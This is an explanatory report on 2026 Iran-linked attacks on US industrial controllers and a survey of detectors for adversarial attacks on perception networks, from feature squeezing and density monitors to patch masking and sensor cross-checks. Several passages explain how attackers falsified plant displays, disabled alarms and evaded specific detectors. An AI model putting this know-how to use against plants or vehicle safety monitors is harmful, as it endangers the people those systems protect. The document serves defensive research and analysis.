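The attacks on American PLCs began more openly. In November 2023, a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into Israeli-made PLCs in water plants and elsewhere. According to the FBI, the group left a message on the screens that began "You have been hacked, down with Israel", so an operator who saw it would know at once that something was wrong.

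*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a campaign in which the attackers were harder to notice. The FBI, CISA and five other US agencies issued this advisory on 7 April and expanded it on 22 July. Since at least March, a group linked to Iran had been disrupting PLCs in water systems, the energy sector and local government. The group used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to devices that were directly accessible from the internet.

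The intruders copied the PLCs' project files, which contain the control program and its settings. They then changed or deleted parts of the program and manipulated data on operators' displays. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to the operator. At one site, the new program kept the normal functions that equipment later in the process depended on, but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. A few of the attacks interrupted operations and cost the victims money.

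The agencies don't give examples of the altered display values, so it is unclear whether the readings were plausible or obviously wrong. EPA (2026) mentioned "software-based mechanical sensor tampering" among the reported disruptions but didn't explain it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026), Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, said of the risk, "Operators see normal displays." That would be the same deception as at Natanz, but the official accounts don't establish that it happened, and none of them mentions a replay.

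#### The July lockouts

Different, cruder attacks followed within days of the July update. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice dated 30 July, the FBI and EPA reported incidents at water utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of two older series of PLC, so operators could not monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and others had flooding.

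An operator whose screen stops updating has reason to check the pump, but a false reading that looks normal gives no such reason. News reports sometimes merged the two campaigns. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) lists disabled alarms among the July attackers' actions, but the CISA statement it quotes mentions only the changed addresses and passwords and their effects. At least one July victim did find altered project files, after noticing that the control programs differed across several of its sites.

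The published figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75 | Devices compromised in the campaign that began in November 2023 | FBI, CISA and partner agencies |
| More than 100 | Internet-exposed water and wastewater systems targeted in July 2026 | CISA |
| More than 30 | Municipal water systems attacked in Minnesota in July 2026 | Minnesota officials |
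| At least 7 | States with incidents reported to the FBI by 30 July 2026 | FBI and EPA |
| At least 12 | States with reported attacks on water systems | Unnamed sources |

CISA's figure, quoted in full in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026), covers targeted systems, so it may include some that the attackers failed to enter. The count of 12 states comes from CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). The agencies have not said how many victims there were in the campaign that altered displays and alarms, so the share of victims who may have seen false readings is unknown.

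It was also unclear in August who was responsible for the July attacks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, US intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind those in Minnesota but had not reached a firm conclusion. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government. In November, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a longer campaign by CyberAv3ngers against water and energy organisations in the US and the UK. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) traces the group's move from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls.

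#### How operators responded

One Monday morning, a water operator in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Crews took the plant offline, and the town asked residents to save water while it drew on a backup tank. Workers then operated the pump by hand and restored the flow within a couple of hours (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*).

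Other places had worse disruption, with CISA (2026) reporting boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI and EPA found that the damage depended partly on whether a PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual control. They advised utilities to practise the switch.

The agencies also told operators to compare the program running on each PLC with a copy known to be good. This can reveal an altered alarm rule even when every reading looks normal. Some PLCs have a physical switch that blocks remote changes, but operators have to check the program before setting the switch, because it would also keep a malicious program in place. Backups need the same check, because an attacker may have altered the program before someone saved it.

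#### Scripts written with AI

The NSA, CISA and three other US agencies described another threat in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026). Unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts that were disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change a PLC's memory and program. The targets included the manufacturing, energy, water, chemical and food sectors. The agencies' list of product families includes the two that Stuxnet attacked.

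The agencies judged that the attackers were mainly exploring plants and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption, and reported no falsified readings or damage. Reading a plant's memory is still a useful first step toward falsifying its readings, because attackers need recordings for a replay attack and must know the real values to create a consistent set of false ones.

The agencies say AI also reduces the skill and time needed to write such tools. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, making the same point: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time." Proctor has a commercial interest in the warning, but Stuxnet's developers had to write code for specific Siemens controllers without AI.

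### Conventional intrusions and learned models

The 2026 attacks were conventional intrusions through exposed connections and weak or missing passwords. Nothing in the official accounts suggests that the intruders tried to cause a machine-learning model to make errors. Even in the August case, the attackers used AI to help write their tools but did not target an AI system.

The attacks matter for learned models because the intruders gained access to points where readings can be falsified. Someone who can rewrite a PLC's program can also change the values it sends to a plant's detector. The stolen project files would help an attacker do this, because they show how the PLC responds to each reading and where its alarm limits are. The campaign therefore makes the well-informed attacker assumed in studies of plants more realistic.

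It is much weaker evidence on whether such an attacker could get past a good detector. Project files describe the control program, but they don't fully describe how the water, pumps and pipes behave, and they may contain nothing about a detector running on another computer. A utility that leaves a PLC open to the internet without a password is also unlikely to have a learned plant detector, so the intruders probably never had to deceive one.

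## Detectors that examine one input at a time

Most detectors that examine one input at a time work on images. A camera image contains thousands of pixel values that are normally consistent with each other, so a detector can look for traces of tampering in one image alone. A single reading from a water tank reveals little, because the same level, such as 0.6 metres, can be normal in the morning and false in the afternoon.

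In their survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) group detectors that run alongside a perception network by whether they monitor the network's input image, its internal activity or its output. They conclude that no single detector covers every risk.

### Why stated confidence is a poor alarm

The cheapest alarm would use a number that the network already produces. A network that classifies signs computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

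p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The network's reported confidence is its largest probability. If the raw scores for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 are 5, 1 and 0, the confidence in 30 is 97.6%. Doubling all three scores raises it to 99.96%. The formula measures only how far one class's score is above the others. It has no option for "none of these" and doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

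An attacker can also raise the network's confidence in a wrong label, because the attack changes the probabilities from which that confidence is read. In the tests for *Feature Squeezing* (2017), some attacks on a network that reads handwritten digits reached an average confidence of 99.99%.

In *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, a bachelor thesis from Karlsruhe, Gasimov (2026) measured how well a network's low confidence separates attacked traffic signs from genuine ones. He used the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that the network is less confident about a random attacked image than about a random genuine one. Guessing gives 50%. In the worst case the result was 19%, so the network was usually more confident about the attacked signs.

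### Comparing outputs before and after simplification

Feature squeezing, one of the early methods, relies on the fact that many digital alterations are fragile. The detector makes simplified copies of the image, for instance by reducing 256 brightness levels per colour to 32, or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The network classifies the original and every copy. For each copy, the detector adds up the differences between the two lists of probabilities:

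s(x) = Σ_c |p_c(x) − p_c(x_simplified)|.

The score is 0 if the two lists are identical and 2 if the network is completely certain of a different label each time. The detector takes the largest score over all copies and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. The designers set this threshold using only genuine images, so that at most 5% of them scored above it.

On new images, the method detected 98.15% of successful attacks on handwritten digits, with a false positive rate of 3.98%. It detected 84.53% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with 4.93% false positives, and 85.94% on the larger photographs of ImageNet, with 8.33% false positives. It did worst against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the oldest and simplest attacks, which changes all pixels in a single step. It caught only 21% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10, probably because FGSM makes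 larger changes, which survive the simplification.

The detector needs no training beyond setting the threshold, but a version that uses three simplified copies of each image has to run the network four times per image. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) soon showed that an attacker who knows the simplifications can evade it.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested image simplification on driving software, as a way to repair images rather than to trigger an alarm. Median smoothing raised average precision on stop signs from 73% to 85% under FGSM. Against the sticker attack RP2, it raised average precision only from 89.0% to 89.5%, and reducing the colour levels changed nothing. A detector that compares outputs before and after simplification would probably find little difference under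 sticker attacks, the case that matters most on a road.

Simplifying an input can also change the output when there is no attack. Chen and colleagues added random noise to pictures of a car 60 to 80 metres ahead, which shifted OpenPilot's distance estimate by 0.14 metres on average. Randomly resizing and padding the noisy images then shifted it by about 24 metres. A detector that compares the estimates before and after resizing and padding would raise false alarms for distant cars.

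### Measuring how unusual the internal activity is

A perception network processes an image in layers, each producing a long list of numbers called features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal images. Before use, the designer runs the training images through the network and computes the mean μ_c of the features for each class c, along with a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The matrix describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

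For a new image x with features f(x), the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class and keeps the smallest:

D²(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

It raises an alarm if D² exceeds the threshold. Unlike ordinary straight-line distance, this measure takes into account which combinations of features are normal.

Suppose a layer has only two features. Each has a variance of 1, and they usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.8. If an image's features differ from the mean of the nearest class by a and b, the formula becomes

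D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

In one image, both features are 1 above the mean, so D² = 0.4/0.36 = 1.1. In another, one feature is 1 above and the other 1 below, so D² = 3.6/0.36 = 10. Both images are the same straight-line distance from the mean. If the features follow a bell curve, 5% of genuine images have a D² above 5.99. A detector with that threshold accepts the first image and raises an alarm for the second.

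Lee and colleagues improved the score in two ways. They shifted each image slightly towards the nearest class before measuring it, which separated normal from abnormal images more clearly, and they combined the distances from several layers. The resulting detector caught 95.8% of images from one strong attack on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 5% of genuine ones. The best earlier method caught 82.9%. Calculating the basic distance adds little computation, but the shift requires at least one extra forward and backward pass through the network.

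#### Density scores

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a single oval cloud. A kernel density score drops this assumption and compares the image with stored examples instead:

KD(x) = Σᵢ k(zᵢ, z).

Here z is the new image's feature list, the zᵢ are the feature lists of training images with the label the network predicted for the new image, and k is large when two lists are close. A low total means few known examples lie nearby, so the detector flags the image when KD falls below a threshold. The computation required grows with the number of stored examples.

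*Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) discusses this score for segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The paper also shows how fragile segmentation is. Under FGSM, the overlap between predicted and correct regions fell from 1.00 to 0.48 when the attack could change pixel values by up to 0.02, and to 0.10 when the limit was 0.10.

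The evidence for their detector is much weaker. The detector is a trained classifier rather than a density score, and they report no detection or false positive rate for any named attack. Its validation accuracy jumps between 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 from one round of training to the next, which suggests they checked it on only a handful of images.

A detector that needs less computation records the range of each feature during normal operation and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. *TERMon* (2026) describes a version that runs directly in hardware. That version missed most attacks at a false positive rate of about 1% and is better suited to detecting gradual changes that persist over many images.

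### The Karlsruhe density monitor

Features can mislead a detector because a successful attack makes them resemble those of the wrong class. If stickers cause a network to read 80 instead of 30, the activity in its last layers may look like that of an ordinary 80 sign. Gasimov therefore measured the density of the image itself, using a normalising flow. This is a network g that turns an image x into a list of numbers and can turn the list back into exactly the same image. Training adjusts g until genuine signs produce numbers that follow a bell curve. The score for a new image is

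s(x) = −log p(g(x)) − log |det ∂g/∂x|,

where p is the density of the bell curve and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or compresses the space around x. A high score means that the image is unlikely to be a genuine sign. Neither the training nor the threshold requires examples of attacks.

Gasimov tested the monitor on four sets of traffic signs, with six classification networks and three digital attacks. The strongest attack reduced the networks' accuracy on German signs from 96–99% to 2–7%. The table gives the area under the curve for that attack, in percent, from the worst network to the best.

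| Signs | Density of the image | Density of the image and early features | Mahalanobis distance | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (GTSRB) | 97–99 | 94–99 | 90–95 | 50–82 |
| US (LISA) | 85–98 | 89–100 | 84–98 | 31–82 |
| Slovenian (DFG) | 80–94 | 85–98 | 80–92 | 42–69 |
| Computer-generated (Synset) | 95–99 | 94–98 | 93–99 | 32–65 |

The thesis concludes that the monitor works better with the image alone than with the image and features combined. Its figures support this for the German signs, but on the US and Slovenian signs the combined version did better for five of the six networks. Speed is a stronger argument for the image-only monitor, which adds 0.3 milliseconds per sign, compared with 3 to 22 milliseconds for the combined one.

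The attacks could change each pixel value by up to a tenth of its full range, which makes them easier to detect than fainter ones. Gasimov didn't test stickers or other patches, which leave most of the image untouched and so may barely affect its density. The attacker also didn't know about the monitor. The results are areas under the curve rather than false positive rates at a fixed threshold, so they don't show how often the monitor would interrupt a normal drive.

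### Training a second network to recognise attacks

A designer can train a second network to tell genuine images from attacked ones, instead of defining what is unusual. *AD²* (February 2026) does this for three simulated attacks on a car's cameras. In one, sound waves disturb the image stabiliser and blur the picture. In another, electromagnetic interference adds coloured stripes. The third changes pixels digitally to make nonexistent objects appear.

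The researchers first measured how blur affected driving on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for another vehicle. Constant blur cut the score of one driving system, Transfuser, from 100 to 0.13. The car completed 65% of the route, with penalties equivalent to about twelve collisions with other vehicles. Blurring only about two images a second still cut the score to 36.

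The other system, Interfuser, saw its score fall from 74 to 1.5 under constant blur. In three runs with electromagnetic interference, it scored 100, better than without an attack. Because the tests used only one route, individual scores depend heavily on chance, but the drop under constant blur is too large to dismiss as chance.

The detector takes images from the left, centre and right cameras at two successive moments, so it uses slightly more than a single input. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One module then compares the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the two moments. The last layer assigns one of four labels, "benign" or one of three attacks, and any attack label raises an alarm. This takes 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card.

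After training on 11,210 samples, the detector labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. The test samples came from a different route but used the same three attacks as the training samples, so the result shows that the detector recognises known attacks in new surroundings, but not whether it would recognise a new attack. A method trained only on normal images distinguished blurred images from normal ones but mostly failed to detect the other two attacks.

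Only 1,780 of the test samples were genuine, and the detector flagged none of them. Even if these samples had been independent, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or about two false alarms a minute for a camera that records 20 images a second.

*AD²* also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the detector. The researchers argue that an adaptive attacker would need sound or radio patterns too precise to produce in a noisy environment. That is plausible for the blur and the stripes, but not for the digital attack, where the attacker already controls individual pixels.

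Some detectors target a single attack. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that projects extra shapes onto road signs. It also describes a detector that counts the shapes in an image and raises an alarm if there are more than a set number. In tests with 530 genuine and 1,558 attacked images, the shape counts of the two groups overlapped only slightly. An attack that adds fewer shapes would presumably go undetected. *AEGIS* (2026) is designed to detect a wider range of attacks by checking whether the image's content is plausible, testing how stable the prediction is, and estimating uncertainty.

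### Finding and masking patches

A sticker changes a small area completely and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A detector can therefore search for that area, cover it and run the perception network again. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to find it. Local gradient smoothing looks for regions where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel, and Jedi looks for regions with unusually dense, irregular detail. Segment and Complete trains a network to mark suspicious pixels, then fills out the marked area to the shape of a patch. PatchZero replaces suspicious pixels with an average colour. Finding a patch can also trigger an alarm, but many of these systems only remove it and continue.

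These methods work when the patch resembles the ones their designers expected. Wu and colleagues evaded the gradient filter with smooth patterns. They evaded Segment and Complete, which is designed for square patches, with realistic patches that had irregular outlines. Masking is also a problem when a patch covers most of an object, because it hides the object too.

Road signs are particularly difficult for patch finders because a genuine sign is a small area with sharp edges and strong colours. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a test of three patch finders. NutNet partly stopped the attack but left the recognition system able to detect only 4% of genuine signs, which makes a car worse off than having no defence. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but seemed to give the least protection.

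Patches that blend into their surroundings are harder to find. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) trained a network to find and mask posters on the road that cause false obstacles to appear. After masking, 4% to 20% of attacks with a conspicuous poster still worked, depending on the distance setting of the test, compared with 7% to 32% for posters that resembled the road surface. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that researchers lack shared collections of patches for comparing such methods.

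### Masking with a guarantee

PatchCleanser (2022) covers one part of the image after another and compares the resulting labels, without trying to find the patch. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German signs. They assumed one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, about 9 centimetres across if a 60-centimetre sign fills the frame. A grid of 36 overlapping masks ensures that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is.

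The network classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label. If they don't, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the minority label stays the same with all these second masks, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. A disagreement could also trigger an alarm, but signs that haven't been tampered with cause disagreements too.

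The guarantee holds if the network correctly labels all 666 masked versions of the clean image, made with 36 single masks and 630 pairs. If someone then adds a patch, the mask that covers it leaves an image identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the network gives the right label. The second round rejects a wrong minority label, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the right label. If the wrong label has the majority, the mask over the patch is in the minority, and the method accepts its label because the network still gives it under every second mask. The final answer is therefore correct even if the attacker knows the method.

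With ordinary networks, the guarantee held for only 1.7% to 4.8% of test signs. It held for none of the 651 speed-limit signs. A mask large enough to hide the patch can also hide the digits in the middle of a speed-limit sign, and without them 30, 50 and 80 look alike.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs with pairs of masks, placed more often over the centre. This raised the guaranteed share to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The better network classified 93.7% of clean signs correctly with the defence, compared with 97.9% without it. Against actual digital patches, the defence raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%.

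The guarantee applies only to images that have a known true label and no patch yet, so it describes performance on a test set and can't certify the answer for a sign the car sees on the road. *MRCert* (2026) claims the first masking method that can certify its answer for an image that may already contain a patch.

Running a network up to 666 times per sign is also slow. At one millisecond a run, 666 runs would take two-thirds of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. Wu and colleagues measured the slowdown from running several networks on a small computer of the kind fitted in vehicles. One perception network processed 66.9 images a second, while an ensemble of ten processed 5.4.

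*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using a single round of masks. A mask of width M covers a patch of width w completely only if the patch's centre lies within a strip of width M − w. Strips placed side by side without gaps cover every position once, and overlapping strips can cover every position k times. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method treats it as the label from the k masks that hid the patch. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, not to its square. On general photographs, the guaranteed share was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with PatchCleanser.

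Both methods rely on a preset maximum patch size, but the attacker chooses the actual size. The full-sign poster used in the RP2 experiments exceeds the maximum that Saxena and colleagues assumed, and attacks with several separate stickers violate the assumption that there is only one patch.

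## Cross-checking sensors, tasks and time in a vehicle

A pattern on the back of a van may cause a perception network to label the van a pedestrian, but it does not change the van's size, its speed or the way it reflects a laser. Cross-checking detectors therefore compare the network's output with evidence from another sensor, another network, earlier images or the laws of physics, and raise an alarm if the evidence doesn't fit. A false object then has to pass several checks at once to avoid detection.

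If an attack passes check i with probability pᵢ, and the checks are independent, it passes all n of them with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Three checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8%, but combining them also produces more false alarms. If each check flags 2% of genuine objects and a single failed check triggers an alarm, the false positive rate is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

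In practice, checks are rarely independent. A sticker that fools one camera will probably fool an identical one too. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) argue in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that duplicate sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows that type of sensor. A second check helps most when the attacker has to do something different to pass it.

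### Camera against lidar

In late fusion, the camera and the lidar each have their own perception network, and software then matches the two lists of objects. Khan and colleagues give the usual rule. The software projects the three-dimensional lidar box onto the camera image and computes how far it overlaps with the camera's box. This overlap ratio is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

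The software treats the two boxes as one object if the ratio of their shared area to their combined area exceeds a threshold. Suppose the camera's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the projected lidar box is the same size but 20 pixels further right. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the ratio is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the boxes match, and the lidar detection supports the camera's.

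A picture of a car painted on the road fails this check because the lidar measures a flat surface. A speed-limit sign with stickers on it passes, because the lidar finds a plate where the camera reports one but can't read the number. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that only cameras can read signs, lane markings and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar can therefore help expose invented or hidden objects, but it offers little protection against altered signs.

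Sensors also disagree when nobody is attacking them. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tried a lidar-based version of their detector, and the lidar network sometimes missed real objects in unaltered data. A rule that raises an alarm whenever only one sensor reports an object would treat each of these misses as an attack. It also wouldn't show which sensor was wrong, which matters for what the car does next.

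Early fusion makes the comparison harder because it merges the camera and lidar data before any network has identified the objects, which leaves no separate results to compare. The stereo attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues also worked on a model that combines stereo images with lidar. A second sensor is not enough if the software merges its data with the false data instead of checking one against the other.

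### Similarity scores in stereo cameras

A stereo camera can look for signs of trouble in its own matching process. For each point x in one image, the software tries many shifts d and computes a matching cost C(x, d), which is low when the two image areas look alike. Normally one shift clearly fits best. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes what happens with a pattern that repeats every s pixels:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n.

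Several shifts then fit almost equally well, which is how the stripes in the earlier stereo example led to a wrong distance.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop their attack, and proposed using similarity scores to detect and suppress the false distances. Such scores can provide a warning when several shifts match almost equally well. An ordinary striped fence would also trigger this warning, which is useful because the distance to the fence is unreliable too.

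But a near-tie doesn't always cause an error. In one *DepthVanish* test, a model estimated the distance to a patch with a simple repeating pattern as 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7 metres. A detector that rejected every ambiguous match would therefore also discard some correct distances.

### Laser shadows

A solid object blocks a lidar's beams, so the lidar receives no echoes from the road directly behind it. The size of this shadow follows from the geometry. For a lidar at height H and an object of height h at distance d, the beam that just clears the top of the object reaches flat ground at distance

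D = dH / (H − h).

With the lidar 2 metres above the road, an object 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away hides the road behind it out to 40 metres from the sensor. If the lidar reports a car at that spot but still receives echoes from the road 10 to 20 metres behind it, the beams have apparently passed through the car. An attacker who adds false points must also remove those echoes to make the object convincing.

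CARLO, a defence from 2020, was an early attempt to detect false lidar objects by checking what they block. Later defences cited in the survey by Zhang and colleagues include Shadow-Catcher, which uses shadows to look for false objects, and ADoPT, which checks whether individual lidar points stay consistent over time.

The shadow test requires visible ground behind the object, so it is of little use if a wall stands there or the road drops away. It also can't flag a real object with a misleading shape, because that object casts a real shadow.

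### Boxes against outlines

A vehicle can also cross-check the outputs of two networks on a single camera image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit use one network that draws a box around each object and another that marks its outline pixel by pixel. A box and an outline count as consistent if they have the same label and their overlap ratio exceeds a threshold such as 50%.

The detector then computes what share of the boxes and what share of the outlines have a consistent partner, and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares. With M matching pairs, N_box boxes and N_out outlines, this simplifies to

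C = 2M / (N_box + N_out).

The detector raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold. If the first network finds ten boxes, the second finds nine outlines, and nine boxes match outlines, C is 18/19, or about 0.95. If an attack makes the first network report 25 boxes while the second finds eight outlines, and three boxes match outlines, C falls to 0.18. The researchers warn that, for one of the pairs they examined, a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms and one of 0.2 would miss attacks.

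Researchers tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 driving images, with digital noise that could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The area under the ROC curve was above 85% for every pair, above 95% for most and 99.9% for the best.

The best pairs consisted of similar networks, even though an attack on one usually harms the other as well. In one such pair, noise designed for the box network cut its average precision from 30.2 to 0.18, and the outline network's from 19.8 to 1.5. Both failed, but they falsely detected different objects in different places, so their results hardly matched. The detector can recognise such an attack, but the car can't then use either network's output.

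An attacker can try to make both networks fail in the same way. Such an attack raised the average score of one pair from 0.1 or less to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images. The area under the curve was still 95% at the setting that put most weight on agreement.

These results come from noise spread over the whole image. An attack on a single object is harder to recognise with this score. Suppose both networks normally find the same ten objects, and a patch hides one pedestrian from the box network. Nine pairs still match, so C is again 18/19, the same as in the harmless scene with ten boxes and nine outlines. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit report that their detector recognised a physical patch on a traffic sign in real time, but in a busy street one missed pedestrian could easily go unnoticed in the score for the whole image. Raising an alarm for each unmatched object would solve this but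 cause more false alarms.

### Labels against movement

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves as its label suggests. The car's tracking software supplies a series of boxes for each object, with their position, height and width. A small recurrent network processes the boxes in order and predicts from them alone whether the object is a car, a pedestrian or something else. If this prediction differs from the perception network's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs about five images, or 0.17 seconds of video at 30 frames a second.

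A stop sign on the back of a truck can pass some checks and fail another. Suppose a screen on the truck displays the sign, and a car follows 20 metres behind. The picture looks like a stop sign, so a box and an outline drawn around it would probably match, and nothing in a single image needs to look wrong. The lidar also detects a solid surface there.

Over time, however, the sign fails to grow. Its width in the image is

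w = fW/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels, W the sign's real width and Z its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears 37.5 pixels wide at 20 metres. If the car approaches a real sign at 36 km/h, the distance halves within a second and the width doubles to 75 pixels. The sign on the truck is still 37.5 pixels wide, because the truck has moved on as well. At a red light this difference disappears, since a real sign wouldn't grow either.

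Man and colleagues tried this with a 40-inch monitor on a moving vehicle and, separately, with a projector. The perception network recognised the displayed stop signs 40% of the time on the monitor and 20% with the projector, and PercepGuard flagged every sign the network recognised. Across all their road experiments, which also used pictures of people and computed patterns, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed were pictures of people shown while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

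On recorded driving scenes, PercepGuard detected more than 99% of attacks not designed to evade it, and about 86% of attacks designed to evade it by manipulating the bounding boxes. Giving it the car's speed and the object's relative speed raised detection of these evasive attacks to 99% in simulation. Speed helps because a tall, narrow box may suggest a pedestrian, but a pedestrian could not stay ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph.

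The false positive rate was 5% on the recorded scenes. At that rate, a car tracking 100 road users would raise about five false alarms, far too many if each one made it brake.

### Several physical clues together

PhySense combines more kinds of evidence. It estimates a three-dimensional box for each object in the camera image and then examines four clues:

- Size: the detector looks up how often each type of object in its training data had similar dimensions. If 950 of 1,000 objects of a certain width were cars, that width alone gives a 95% probability of a car.
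- Texture: it compares the surface in eight small areas with typical surfaces, such as metal or cloth.
- Behaviour: a network trained on 13,857 annotated examples recognises actions such as turning left, and simple physical rules exclude impossible answers.
- Interaction: the detector checks how nearby road users respond. A driver behind a mislabelled car still matches its speed and keeps a distance.

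For every possible set of labels, PhySense adds up the evidence:

E = Σₖ (aₖ + w₁bₖ) + Σₖⱼ w₂iₖⱼ.

Here aₖ is the support that size and texture give to the label of object k, bₖ is the support from its behaviour, and iₖⱼ is 1 if objects k and j interact and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the labels, and training determines them. PhySense chooses the labels with the highest total. If one differs from the perception network's label, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests its own label as a correction.

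Yu and colleagues tested the method on two public driving data sets and on scenes from the CARLA simulator. It detected over 99% of the wrong labels and suggested the right one for at least 98%. Removing size from the clues it used cut the share of correct suggestions from 98% to 70%, a larger drop than removing any other clue caused. The false positive rate was about 5% on two of the three data sets and zero on the third. Most errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which would rarely change how a vehicle should drive. Each check took 0.037 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre.

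Yu and colleagues also drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours in car parks and on residential streets and main roads. They report that performance was slightly lower than on the recorded data because other objects sometimes blocked the view.

In a comparison run by developers of a rival method, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of the attacks but had a false positive rate of 23.3%, more than four times the figure in its own paper. They explain that attacks that worked only in some images left gaps in the tracks, so objects seemed to jump and PercepGuard mistook some cyclists for vehicles. Although they were testing a competitor, their explanation is plausible, because errors in the tracking software affect any detector that relies on tracks.

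Both detectors look for wrong labels on objects the perception network has found. If a patch hides a stop sign from the network completely, the detectors have no box, track or label to check.

### Networks that change with every image

AdROD, by Wu and colleagues, addresses hidden objects. It starts with an ordinary perception network and uses random numbers to generate slightly different versions of it for every image. For a layer with weights Θ, the new weights are

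Θ′ = Θ + BA,

where B and A are small matrices that a generator network computes from the random numbers. Because the matrices are small, the generator needs about 10 million parameters instead of the 635 million that an earlier design would require. Each version also receives its own scrambled copy of the image, with the pixels rearranged inside blocks of four by four, and has learned to read images scrambled in this way. A patch that hides a sign from the original network is then unlikely to hide it from every version.

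AdROD has two modes. In continuous mode, it applies ten versions to every image and measures how much their outputs differ on whether an object is present at each location. A faint detection is normally hard to interpret because it could be a hidden sign or a harmless error. Wu and colleagues found that the outputs differ much more over attacked objects than over harmless errors, so AdROD keeps the faint detections where the outputs differ most, along with all the confident ones.

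The on-demand mode needs less computation because it normally runs only the original network and tracks each object. If an object disappears for three images without first shrinking or moving out of view, AdROD generates new versions of the network until one of them detects the object again. This mode processes 68.7 images a second when nothing is wrong and 13.9 during an attack, while the continuous mode always processes 5.4.

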